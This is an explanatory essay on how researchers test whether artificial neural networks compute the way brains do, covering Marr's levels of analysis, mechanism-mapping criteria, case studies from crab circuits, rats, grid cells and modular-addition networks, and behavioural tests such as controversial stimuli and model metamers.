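# Testing whether a neural network computes the way the brain does

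## What it means for a network and a brain to share a mechanism

An artificial neural network is a computer program built from many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit adds up weighted inputs from other units, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights until the program does some task well. The design is loosely based on the nervous system. Since about 2014, neuroscientists have trained networks on tasks that people or animals can do, then used each trained network as a model of the part of the brain that does the same task. Whether such a model works as the brain does, or only arrives at the same answers, is a question for neuroscience, psychology and the philosophy of science.

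Vision is the best-studied case. In monkeys and humans, the ventral visual stream, a chain of brain areas that supports object recognition, runs from the primary visual cortex (V1) through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (Cao and Yamins, 2021) reviews experiments in which researchers trained networks to sort photographs into a thousand categories and then compared the networks with recordings from macaques. The researchers used no brain data in training. Weighted sums of units near the top of such a network accounted for about half the variance in the responses of IT neurons, and units in the middle layers best predicted the responses of V4 neurons. Because of results like these, some researchers hold that an image-recognition network works like the primate visual system. What would make that true?

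### Function, algorithm, implementation

A network could compute the way the visual system does in three senses. The two might compute the same function, so that they agree on the label for every image. They might use the same algorithm, going through the same intermediate steps and keeping track of the same intermediate variables. Or they might share an implementation, with the network's units and connections corresponding to particular cells and synapses. Two systems can compute the same function with different algorithms, and they can run the same algorithm on different hardware.

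The division comes from the vision scientist David Marr, who explained it in *Vision* (Marr, 1982) using a supermarket cash register. The top level, which he called computational theory, covers what the machine does and why. The register adds because addition fits how we think prices should combine. For example, the order of the goods should not change the bill, and returning an item should cancel its price. The middle level covers representation and algorithm. The register might store numbers as decimal digits and add them from the right, carrying when a column exceeds nine, or it might store them in binary and follow other rules. The bottom level is the hardware. A child adding on paper may be using the same algorithm as the register's transistors, and two engineers once built a machine out of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, that plays noughts and crosses by the standard unbeatable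 method. The choice of three levels is a matter of convenience. An earlier working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976), had four, with a separate level at which an algorithm becomes tied to particular mechanisms.

Cognitive scientists have a second pair of terms for this distinction, which they usually credit to Zenon Pylyshyn. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same input-output function, and strongly equivalent if they also get from input to output in the same way. For example, as Pylyshyn points out in *What is Cognitive Science?*, a computer adds by binary operations that nobody learns at school, so a program that gets every sum right may still not explain how people add. More generally, Dawson (2013) notes in *Mind Body World* that infinitely many algorithms compute any given input-output function.

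In *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, the philosopher David Buller gives the exact definition of a shared mechanism, which he calls strong equivalence. Two procedures are weakly equivalent if they give the same output for every input. They are strongly equivalent only if, in addition, every intermediate state S of one has exactly one counterpart f(S) in the other, and whenever the first procedure goes from S₁ to S₂, the second goes from f(S₁) to f(S₂). Buller takes an example from Owen Flanagan, in which a computer returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126 for the inputs 1 to 6. The rule (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n fits these outputs, and so does the same product plus (2n − n). The two rules agree on every input, but a machine that follows the second has to work out 2n along the way and a machine that follows the first does not. Flanagan was content to count both rules as explanations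 of the computer. Buller objects that they are incompatible hypotheses about what happens inside it, which seems plainly right for anyone asking how the machine works.

Choosing the simpler rule is a poor way to settle such cases, because brains don't always do things the simplest way. Buller cites a 1966 experiment by Saul Sternberg as evidence. People saw a list of one to six digits and, two seconds later, a single digit, and had to say whether it had been on the list. Their response times grew with the length of the list but did not depend on where in the list the digit had appeared. This suggests that they scanned the whole list even after finding the digit, whereas a sensible engineer would have stopped the search there.

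The experiment also shows that "behaviour" can include more than the final answer. Response times and errors carry information about intermediate steps. Marr reports that experiments on human perception ruled out the first algorithm that he and Tomaso Poggio proposed for stereo vision (working out depth from the two eyes' images), because different algorithms fail in different ways when the input is poor. This does not contradict Buller, who is asking about procedures whose outputs never differ, even when the input is poor. No record of inputs and outputs can distinguish between such procedures.

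For the visual system, even the claim that a network and a brain share a function needs qualifying. The function is roughly the ability to recognise an orange in any light and from any side, and to tell a lemon from a tennis ball. A network can match people's average accuracy at this and still make mistakes on different pictures from the ones people get wrong. Cao and Yamins report that the errors of trained networks largely, but not completely, resemble those of humans and monkeys. Strict input-output equivalence is therefore an idealisation in the opening example.

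### Which parts correspond to which

Buller's definition depends on the function f, which pairs the states of one system with the states of the other. A claim that a network shares a mechanism with a brain must similarly specify the level at which the two are supposed to match and what corresponds to what. Otherwise the claim is either obviously false or nearly empty. It is false at the level of cells, since the units in these networks emit no spikes (the brief electrical pulses by which neurons signal) and do not divide into excitatory and inhibitory types. But two human brains would not match cell by cell either. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, point out that the number of neurons in the human neocortex can differ between people by up to a factor of two, and that even the number of functionally distinct areas varies.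 Requiring a match at that level would therefore mean that no two people see by the same mechanism. The claim is nearly empty if it requires only the right labels, because a giant table of pictures and names would then qualify.

Philosophers of science have tried to say what should lie between these extremes. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) adopts an account in which a mechanistic explanation describes the organised parts and activities that produce a phenomenon, whereas a purely descriptive model restates the phenomenon, perhaps in equations. The standard test for telling them apart is the model-to-mechanism-mapping ("3M") requirement from Kaplan and Craver's *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011). The variables in the model must correspond to identifiable components, activities and organisational features of the real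 mechanism, and the dependencies between those variables must correspond to causal relations between the components.

Kaplan and Craver also made a stronger claim, that all explanation in neuroscience is mechanistic. Ross reports in *Dynamical Models and Explanation* that this claim met considerable resistance from people who think some mathematical models explain without reference to the underlying mechanism. We don't need to settle that dispute here, because someone who says that a network works *like* the visual system is making a claim about mechanism, and 3M is a fair statement of what that claim involves.

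The harder issue is how much detail the mapping may leave out. Cao and Yamins defend a permissive answer, which they call 3M++. It adds two requirements meant to set the right level of abstraction. First, a model must be runnable, meaning that it takes the same kind of input as the real system and produces the behaviour in question on new examples. A diagram with one box for V4 and another for IT fails this requirement because it cannot turn pixels into labels. The model must keep enough internal detail to produce the behaviour, but it may omit everything below that level, such as ion channels in the brain or transistors in the computer.

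The second requirement concerns the mapping itself. Because no two animals match neuron for neuron, physiologists already need some transformation to line up one animal's data with another's. Cao and Yamins propose to use exactly that transformation, whatever it turns out to be, between model and animal. For higher visual areas the usual choice is a linear map. If r(x) is the response of one neuron to image x, and m₁(x), m₂(x) and so on are the responses of the units in one layer of the network, then the mapping says

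r(x) ≈ a₁m₁(x) + a₂m₂(x) + … + aₖmₖ(x),

where the weights a₁ to aₖ stay the same for every image. The sum on the right is a "synthetic neuron" made out of network units. Replace the network units with neurons from a second monkey and the formula describes how one monkey's brain predicts another's.

Allowing any linear map between two sets of responses is still strict enough to tell brain areas apart. V4 and IT are related by nonlinear processing, so no linear map should carry one fully onto the other. In recordings, V4 in one animal does resemble V4 in another, up to a linear map, much more than it resembles IT in the same animal. But linearity was a working assumption, and Cao and Yamins acknowledged in 2021 that no single experiment had collected enough data to test it. Thobani and colleagues, including Cao and Yamins, have since made the choice of transformations empirical by taking the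 strictest class that still maps responses between individuals as accurately as possible. They also require the mapping to work in both directions, which is sensible because a network with many features the brain lacks might predict the brain well and yet be impossible to predict from it.

Cao and Yamins's examples of networks that fail their standard include a seven-layer network that other researchers trained to reproduce the input-output behaviour of a detailed biophysical simulation of a single cortical neuron. The network reproduced this behaviour very well on data held back from training. But its seven layers don't correspond to seven subsystems of the cell, and its weights don't represent anything physical, so it predicts the neuron without sharing its mechanism. Another example is a network with a single enormous hidden layer. In theory, such a network can approximate any function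 that a deep network computes, but its mapping to a chain of visual areas would look nothing like the mapping from one monkey to another.

By the same standard, Cao and Yamins count deep image-recognition networks as reasonably good mechanistic models of the ventral stream at the level of firing rates, though they grant that a complete model would have to predict everything about one animal's brain that another animal's brain predicts. The philosopher Bojana Grujičić disagrees in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*. She accepts 3M and accepts that abstract models can be mechanistic, but denies that the evidence shows these networks meet the standard. She criticises representational similarity analysis, which compares two systems by which stimuli each treats as alike. Researchers can measure that likeness in several ways, each picking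 out different features of the activity, and the method doesn't determine which features matter for recognising objects. In *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics to predict and control brain responses*, Grujičić and Illari raise a parallel worry about linear maps, that the information that goes into a synthetic neuron may not be information the network itself relies on to recognise something.

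That second worry concerns the weak point of the permissive view. Kaplan and Craver's second condition is about causal relations, but a good linear fit shows only that variables in the two systems correspond. Cao and Yamins also require the model's states to change from step to step as the brain's do, but their evidence for this is again prediction of activity, area by area. The match between the order of the layers and the order of the areas is some evidence of a shared mechanism. Stronger evidence would be that a change in V4 alters IT in the same way that a change in the middle layers alters the top of the network.

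The two sides also differ over what an "algorithm" in a brain would look like. Marr expected something concise, with steps a person could follow. Cao and Yamins suspect that much of the brain has no such description, only large populations of cells that perform the task through their joint activity. If so, "same algorithm" has to mean something like "same sequence of population states, up to the agreed transformation". According to *Mechanistic?* (2024), researchers who study language models at first followed Marr and used "mechanism" for a model's internal algorithm. On both views, a mechanism consists of the parts of a system, what each part does, and how the parts act on one another to turn input into output, though the size of the parts differs between the two.

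### What researchers can observe

Researchers can observe rather little of this in a brain. Behaviour, such as choices, errors and response times, is the easiest to record. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, a slow and indirect sign of activity that pools many cells at each point. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages at the scalp with millisecond timing, but shows only roughly where the signal arose. Electrodes in the tissue record the spikes of individual neurons, but only a tiny share of them, and mostly in animals, because in people they require surgery that doctors perform for medical reasons. Researchers then usually average the recordings over time windows, cells or repeated trials. Some quantities in a model are hard to measure in a brain by any of these methods. Thobani and colleagues give the example of the summed input to a neuron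 before it fires, and *On the role of theory and modeling in neuroscience* (2020) makes the general point that many processes in mechanistic models cannot be measured at the same time, in some cases even in principle.

Experimenters can also interfere with a brain. They can stimulate a region electrically or magnetically, give drugs that act on particular receptors, remove genes, or use optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that a flash switches them on or off. These methods reach some cells and miss others, and the more precise ones are used mostly in animals.

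An artificial network has none of these limits. Its owner can read every unit and weight on as many inputs as needed, set any of them to any value, and run the network again. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) contrasts this with weather, brains and economies, which cannot be measured and manipulated so exactly. But complete access does not by itself explain how a network works. A list of a billion weights fully describes the network at the lowest level without showing which larger parts, if any, perform which functions.

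Researchers often use three tools in this work. An encoding model is a fitted mapping, usually linear like the one above, that predicts brain responses from a network's internal activity. A decoder is a simple classifier trained to read a variable, such as an object's category, from recorded activity. It is usually called a probe when the activity comes from an artificial network. A perturbation changes internal activity directly so that the experimenter can see what else changes as a result.

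The complaint that neuroscience has "only input-output correlations" to go on is therefore about half right. It fits much of the work on humans, in which researchers relate what a person sees or hears to an answer or a scan. In some animal experiments, however, researchers silence or excite chosen cells and observe the effects. The result that prompted the opening claim came from electrodes in monkeys, but it is still a correlation. An encoding score measures how closely two signals rise and fall together while the same series of images drives both. The activity of the network's units and the monkey's neurons may match because they compute in the same way, or because they respond to something in the images through different computations.

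## Known cases of the same behaviour from different mechanisms

Work on crabs, rats and small trained networks suggests that evolution and training do not always settle on the same mechanism for a given behaviour, although in each case it is debatable how different the mechanisms really are. If evolution and training did always find the same solution, it would hardly matter in practice that infinitely many algorithms can compute the same function.

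### A stomach rhythm that many circuits can produce

Crabs and lobsters have a small cluster of neurons that drives the stomach muscles. One circuit in this cluster produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three types of neuron repeatedly fire bursts in a fixed order. Modellers often reduce this circuit to three cells, a pacemaker and two followers, with seven inhibitory synapses between them, as in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*. Each cell has several types of ion channel, the pores through which current crosses its membrane. A model needs a conductance, a measure of how readily current passes, for each channel type and synapse.

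In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated about twenty million versions of this circuit, with different combinations of cell properties and synaptic strengths. They checked each version against measurements of the real rhythm, such as how long a cycle lasts and when in the cycle each cell fires. Only about two percent, some 400,000 circuits, met every criterion, so the rhythm does depend on the settings, but the circuits that produced it differed widely. Paclet and Duprat (2026) report in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* that circuits with the same rhythm had synaptic conductances that ranged over two orders of magnitude. A more recent simulation study, *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, assembled model circuits that all fired in the same order with similar timing. Seven of their 15 parameters still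 ranged over more than 94% of the values the modellers allowed.

Simulations can show which circuits would work, but recordings are needed to show how the circuits in real animals cope when conditions change. When a crab warms by 15°C, the rhythm runs two to three times as fast, yet the cells keep the same order and relative timing. *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit* describes an attempt to reproduce this in a model. The model has 31 conductances to choose, plus 24 numbers for how strongly each process speeds up with heat. The paper considers it virtually impossible to find a working set at random, but a search algorithm found some. Matching the animal at one temperature is evidently much easier than matching it across the range it lives in.

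Daniel Powell and colleagues made a similar point in 2021 with real circuits. As Paclet and Duprat describe it, two circuits that drive the crab's gastric mill (the teeth inside its stomach) behaved alike under normal conditions. One perturbation made them behave differently, while another left them indistinguishable. Changing the conditions can therefore reveal a difference that doesn't show in ordinary behaviour, but only if the experimenter picks the right change.

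Whether the 400,000 circuits count as different mechanisms depends on the question. They all share one wiring diagram, with the same three cells in the same roles, so one explanation of why the cells fire in turn may cover most of them. But predicting what happens when a drug blocks one type of channel requires knowing the conductances, and these have little in common across the circuits.

### Rats that do one task in different ways

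The crab results don't show whether anything similar happens when an animal makes a decision. Pagan, Tang and colleagues studied this in rats in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* (2024). On each trial, a rat heard 1.3 seconds of brief tones, about 40 per second. Each tone came from the left or the right and was either high or low. A cue beforehand indicated whether the rat should respond to location or frequency. In location trials, it had to turn towards the side that had played more tones. In frequency trials, it had to turn right if most tones were high and left if most were low. The same sounds could therefore require opposite responses, depending on the cue. Most rats took two to five months to learn the task.

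To do the task, a rat has to add up one kind of evidence and ignore the other. The irrelevant evidence still showed up clearly in the rats' frontal cortex, as it had in macaques that did a visual version of the task, so the brain doesn't block it before it reaches the regions that make the decision. The brain must stop it from affecting the choice after it arrives, or change the form in which it arrives.

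The researchers worked out the possibilities by treating the activity of all the recorded neurons at one moment as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. While a rat listened, this point moved along a nearly straight line, the "choice axis", and its position on the line predicted which way the rat would turn. The theory assumes that activity can rest anywhere on the line, which is how the network would remember the running total. A tone pushes the activity in some direction i, usually off the line, and the connections among the neurons then pull it back to the line at a new place. The net movement along the line is the dot product s · i, where the "selection vector" s summarises the effect of those connections. A tone must move the total further when its feature is relevant, so s · i has to be larger in that context. The difference between contexts splits exactly into three terms:

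Δ(s · i) = s̄ · Δi∥ + s̄ · Δi⊥ + Δs · ī

Here Δ means the difference between the two contexts and a bar means the average over them. The term s̄ · Δi∥ is direct input modulation, in which context changes how strongly a tone pushes activity along the choice axis. In indirect input modulation, s̄ · Δi⊥, context changes the push at right angles to the axis, and the network's dynamics later turn this into movement along it. In selection vector modulation, Δs · ī, the tone may arrive in the same form in both contexts, but the network processes it differently. Any network that does the task and fits the assumptions uses some mixture of these three mechanisms.

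Averaging brain activity over many trials could not distinguish between the mixtures of mechanisms. Pagan and colleagues built artificial networks with different chosen mixtures, and every network did the task and produced average activity much like the rats'. The networks differed in their response to a single tone. With direct input modulation, activity in the two contexts separates along the choice axis at once, while with either of the other mechanisms the gap starts at zero and widens as the activity settles back onto the line. Because the tones came at random but known times, the researchers could estimate this gap from recordings of 3,495 neurons in seven rats.

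The gap opened quickly in some rats and slowly in others, and the speed could differ between location and frequency in the same rat. The theory predicted that if context takes time to have its effect, a tone just before the decision should sway the rat almost equally whether or not its feature is relevant, whereas an earlier tone should matter much more when its feature is relevant. If context acts at once, the effect of relevance should not depend on when the tone plays. To avoid a spurious match, the researchers measured the neural effect with tones from the first half of each trial and the behavioural effect with tones from the second half. The two measures correlated at −0.73, negative as the theory predicted. Behavioural data from 18 rats showed a similarly wide spread.

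This is probably the best evidence that healthy animals can reach similar scores in different ways, but it has limits. The sample was only seven rats, and the method separates fast selection from slow selection without showing whether a slow rat changes its inputs or the way its neurons then act on one another. The rats were also only similar in accuracy, not in all their behaviour. They gave different weight to early and late tones, so a finer measure of behaviour picked up some of the differences that the accuracy scores missed.

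The researchers also trained 1,000 artificial networks from random starting weights by the usual method. Most ended up near pure selection vector modulation. Valerio Mante and colleagues had proposed this mechanism as the brain's solution, partly because their trained networks used it. The rat data suggest that networks may agree in this way more because of the training method than because of the task.

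### Networks that track position without grid cells

Research on grid cells at first seemed to suggest, by contrast, that one task has one natural solution. These neurons, in the entorhinal cortex of mammals, fire whenever the animal is at any corner of an imaginary triangular lattice covering the floor. Place cells, in the neighbouring hippocampus, fire at one or a few particular spots. Both probably help with path integration, keeping track of one's position by adding up one's own movements. From 2018, several groups trained recurrent networks, in which activity at one moment feeds into activity at the next, on path integration and reported that some units developed grid-like firing. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues reported in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* that networks trained this way develop hexagonal grid cells if their firing rates cannot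 go below zero. On this view, grid cells exist because a network learns them when it has to path-integrate.

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained more than 11,000 networks to test how generally grid cells emerge in networks that learn to track their position. Each network received a starting position in a simulated arena 2.2 metres square and a stream of velocities, then had to report its location. The researchers varied the architecture, activation function, training algorithm and answer format, concentrating on settings close to those that had produced grid cells before. They counted a network as successful if its error was below 10 centimetres, and as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored above a threshold for grid-like firing. Both the one-unit criterion and the choice of settings should have favoured grid cells.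 Nearly 90% of the networks learned the task, but only about 10% of those had any grid-like unit, according to the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022).

Whether grid cells appeared depended on the format of the networks' output. None appeared when the networks had to give x and y coordinates, or a distance and an angle, or when each output unit had to be active in a simple bump around one location. They appeared when each output unit had to be active near its location and suppressed in a ring around it. The outputs are meant to represent place cells, but Schaeffer and colleagues point out that real place cells have no such ring and often fire in several places. Even with a ring, the exact shape mattered. In one search within the range where theory predicted grid cells, only one run out of 1,086 scored higher than the original setup,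 and two runs that repeated that run's settings with different random seeds did not. The width of the bumps fixed the spacing of the lattice, and almost every network had only one spacing. Real grid cells come in groups, with spacings that grow by a factor of roughly 1.4 from one group to the next.

Sorscher, Ganguli and others replied within weeks. In *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2022), they argued that grid cells had appeared reliably where their theory predicted them and had not appeared where it predicted none. *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2019) sets out that theory, in which training pushes the network towards the internal patterns that best reconstruct its target outputs. The best patterns depend on how the targets at different locations correlate. Targets shaped like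 a bump with a suppressing ring around it concentrate those correlations at one spatial wavelength. This encourages units to form waves of that wavelength, and three such waves at 60 degrees to one another add up to a triangular lattice. On this account, the thousands of networks without grid cells don't count against the theory, because most of them had the wrong kind of target.

Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, replied that this conceded their main point. The theory concerns the targets and does not mention path integration. Sorscher's group had itself obtained grid-like units in a shallow network that received no velocity signal and so could not path-integrate. I think this is the strongest argument in the exchange.

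Schaeffer and colleagues also found the theory unreliable under the conditions it was meant to cover. The reply had shown grid cells for bump widths between 11 and 13 centimetres. When they tested widths from 8 to 20 centimetres, small changes could make the grid cells disappear. The team behind the reply had also released code in which simple bumps without a ring produced lattices, though square ones. These lattices vanished when Schaeffer's team reduced dropout (randomly switching off units during training) or changed the learning rate, but the network still tracked position just as well.

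The two sides are closer than the tone of their exchange suggests, since both accounts imply that a network can track position well without grid cells and that something besides path integration is needed to produce them. They disagree about how reliably the proposed extra ingredient works and whether the brain has anything like it. Another candidate comes from Xu and colleagues, who obtained lattices from simple bumps in 2022 by also requiring the network's internal code to preserve distances. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of theories that explain grid cells by their purpose, still explains them by path integration, but combined with efficient, nonlinear coding of position.

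This case may not be an example of different mechanisms, because a grid score describes where a unit fires, and two networks whose units fire in different places might still add up velocities in a similar way. The result is stronger evidence against inferring a shared purpose from brain-like units. Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London who was not involved, told the McGovern Institute that reproducing an existing result is less impressive than predicting a new one, because networks have so many adjustable parameters.

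### Two ways to add on a clock face

In small enough networks, researchers can try to identify the algorithm itself. A favourite test is modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues described how a small transformer, the type of network that language models use, did such sums. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this method the "clock" and reported that similar networks used another, the "pizza". Their networks added numbers modulo 59, and both kinds reached perfect accuracy, so they gave the same final answer for every one of the 3,481 possible pairs of inputs.

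Both methods begin by placing each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/59 for some whole number k. The clock then adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates, since

cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b)),

and a matching identity gives the sine. It scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. The multiplication depends on attention, the part of a transformer that adjusts how much weight each input gets.

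The pizza needs no multiplication. It takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find which thin slice of the disc the midpoint is in. Absolute values are enough for this, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The resulting score is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

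The extra factor shrinks as the two numbers get further apart on the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre and the method cannot tell them apart. The networks compensate by using several circles with different values of k. When Zhong and colleagues cut one pizza network down to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

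The researchers had several reasons to think the pizza and the clock were different algorithms. In the pizza, a small change to either number's position should have the same effect on the score, while in the clock the effects should generally differ. This symmetry measured 99% in a network with fixed attention and 33% in one with ordinary attention. For single circles in the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in scores and the clock formula about 75%. As the researchers turned attention up across many training runs, the networks switched from pizza to clock, with wider networks switching at higher levels of attention.

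The finding became a standard counterexample to the "universality hypothesis", the idea that similar networks trained on similar data learn similar circuits. Two papers from 2025 dispute that it is a counterexample. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clocks, pizzas and several simpler networks all carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, neurons that share a value of k respond to a set of candidate answers close together on their own circle. Neurons with other values of k respond to other sets, and the correct answer is where the sets overlap. McCracken and colleagues accept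 that the underlying circuits may differ, much as two programs can carry out the same search with different data structures.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further and deny that the clock, as originally described, arises in practice. They start from the finding that a neuron in the first hidden layer receives an input close to

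cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′),

where φ and φ′ are fixed offsets for that neuron. They prove that if the two offsets are equal, the inputs to a group of such neurons form a flat disc, as in the pizza. If the offsets are independent, the inputs form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Neither case gives the clock's circle. The researchers then trained 703 networks of each design and found that the offsets nearly always matched, with or without adjustable attention. They also examined a clock and a pizza that Zhong's team had published, and in both of them two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, in the shape of a disc.

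The two networks give the same answers and fit the same abstract recipe, and their activity has nearly the same shape at one important stage. They differ in whether attention responds to the input and in how their scores react to small changes in either number. These findings are compatible because they concern different stages and different levels of detail. Buller's definition of strong equivalence requires every intermediate state to match, so whether the networks share a mechanism by that definition depends on what counts as a state. The clock and the pizza are one algorithm if a state is a set of candidate answers, but two if it is the network's exact activity.

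Neither choice is wrong, but they support different predictions. The abstract recipe predicts roughly how many circles a network will learn, a number that grows with the logarithm of the modulus. When Zhong and colleagues stripped their networks down to one circle at a time, the pizza's accuracy dropped to zero for pairs of numbers at certain distances from each other, while the clock's accuracy did not depend on distance. The abstract recipe does not predict this difference.

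## Experiments that compare the behaviour of models and people

The rats that sorted tones by location or frequency were about equally accurate, and it took a closer analysis of their choices to reveal some of the differences in how they did it. Researchers who compare networks with people have likewise moved from overall accuracy to individual mistakes, and now design stimuli specifically to expose differences. These tests have ruled out many claims of similarity but cannot prove one, because different mechanisms can behave identically on every input.

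### From accuracy to individual mistakes

A network may label photographs as accurately as people do by relying on features that people never use. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, imagine a network that learns to tell pets from wild animals. Owners tend to photograph pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras, so the network could do well by detecting traces the camera leaves in the image. A network that relied on the animal's appearance might score lower but work more like a person.

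Comparing mistakes image by image is more demanding, but raw agreement is misleading. Two observers who are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of images even if their mistakes are unrelated (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). In 2020 Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann proposed a measure called error consistency, which corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

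κ is zero if the two observers' mistakes coincide only as often as chance predicts, and one if both fail on exactly the same images. If chance predicts 82% agreement, an observed agreement of 91% gives κ = 0.5.

Ordinary test images limit what this measure can show, because accurate networks make few mistakes on them and mostly agree with one another. Some of the mistakes they share with people may also occur only because a picture is blurred or ambiguous. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) describes a more general complaint by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, who think there is remarkably weak evidence that networks recognise objects the way people do. They want severe tests, meaning tests that a claim would probably fail if it were false. Photographs that nearly every good network labels correctly do not meet this standard.

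### Images and sentences on which models disagree

Golan and colleagues made the test harder by synthesising images that two networks classify differently. Suppose network A should find a 7 in an image and network B a 3. Their search looks for an image x with a high value of

c(x) = min{ p_A(7|x), 1 − p_A(3|x), p_B(3|x), 1 − p_B(7|x) },

where p_A(7|x) is the probability that network A gives to there being a 7 in the image. The smallest of the four terms is high only if A finds a 7 and no 3 while B finds a 3 and no 7. The search starts from random noise and changes the pixels a little at a time in whatever direction raises c. People cannot agree with both networks about the result, so every such "controversial" image counts against at least one of them.

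In the first experiment, 30 people saw 720 controversial images made using nine digit-recognition models, along with 100 ordinary handwritten digits. The participants rated how likely each digit was to be present, and the researchers correlated these ratings with each model's. The researchers also estimated a noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach given how much people differ, by measuring how well the average of the other participants' ratings predicted each person's.

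Most of the models were discriminative, meaning they had learned only to map images to labels. When the search looked for images on which two of these models disagreed, the results usually looked meaningless to people, although both models detected digits in them with high confidence. The model that best predicted people's ratings was generative. It learns what images of each digit look like and picks the digit that best accounts for the image. A second experiment used seven models, 60 people and small photographs of ten kinds of object. The best predictor there was a hybrid model, trained both to classify images and to model which images are likely. No model in either experiment reached the noise ceiling.

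Golan and colleagues take this as a hint that human recognition is partly generative. The hybrid had the same architecture as one of the discriminative networks it beat, which supports their interpretation. But the true model should predict people best on ordinary images too, and the generative model predicted them less well than the discriminative ones on ordinary digits, while a conventional classifier did best on ordinary photographs.

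Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, applied the idea to language. They showed 100 English speakers pairs of eight-word sentences and asked which sentence they would be more likely to come across. They compared the answers with the probabilities nine language models gave the same sentences. The models ranged from a table of how often pairs of words occur together to GPT-2, a transformer from 2019. All nine, including the table, predicted people's choices about equally well on random pairs of sentences from Reddit. Differences appeared when the researchers chose pairs on which two models disagreed. The differences grew when the researchers replaced words to increase the disagreement, and the weakest models then did worse than chance.

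GPT-2 predicted people's choices between sentences best overall, but it also failed on some pairs. The researchers replaced words in a natural sentence so that one model rated it less probable but another did not. For example, "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" became "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys", which ELECTRA, another transformer, rated at least as probable as the original. People usually preferred the natural sentence. Every model, including GPT-2, predicted their choices at below chance when it rated the altered sentence at least as probable as the natural one.

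These models are now far out of date, so their ranking is mainly of historical interest. The more lasting result is that tests with random sentences could not distinguish a frequency table from a transformer. But a search for controversial stimuli finds only inputs on which the candidate models disagree, so it misses any image that they all get wrong in the same way.

### Stimuli that a model treats as identical

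Another kind of designed stimulus requires only one model. Vision scientists call two lights metamers if they differ physically but look the same to people. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to networks. Any system that recognises a word in every voice has to discard some information about the voice. If a network discards the same information as people do, people should still recognise a sound that differs from the original only in that information.

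The researchers first recorded the activity of one stage of a network in response to a natural image or sound. They then adjusted random noise until it produced almost the same activity at that stage. Each stage in these networks receives its input from the stages before it, so a match at one stage carries through to all the later ones, including the final label. They kept the adjusted noise, called a metamer, only if its activity matched the original's far more closely than the activities of two random natural examples matched each other, and only if the network gave the metamer and the original the same label. People then sorted the images into 16 categories, or identified a spoken word from 793 possibilities.

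Metamers from early stages looked or sounded much like the originals, and people recognised them. Recognition fell at later stages and was close to chance at the last ones, where many of the images looked like static. This happened with all ten standard vision networks and both standard speech networks. Networks trained without labels did no better, which fits earlier evidence that their classification errors are no more human-like. Training networks to rely less on texture and more on shape did not help either.

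Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered slightly to mislead it, makes the network more robust to such alterations. People recognised metamers from networks trained this way much more often, though still less often than natural images. Robustness itself doesn't seem to be the reason. Feather and colleagues compared two modified versions of one network that were about equally robust. One had a front end modelled on the primary visual cortex, and the other filtered out fine detail before reducing the resolution of its internal signals. The version with the filters produced far more recognisable metamers, even though the other version's design seemed closer to the brain's.

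Other networks also failed to recognise most late-stage metamers, and the ones they did recognise tended to be those that people recognised. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems peculiar to that network. Each person may have similar quirks, but nobody can check this in the same way because it would require matching activity inside a brain. Feather and colleagues reply that a recognition system need not have such quirks, since changes in training and architecture greatly reduced them. That does not show that people lack them. *MAME* takes a more direct approach, using people's perceptual responses to guide the search for metamers.

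When the experiments were run, three of the networks that failed ranked first, second and fourth on a leading benchmark of how well models predict responses in the primate visual system. Across 26 vision networks, benchmark scores did not correlate significantly with how recognisable the metamers were.

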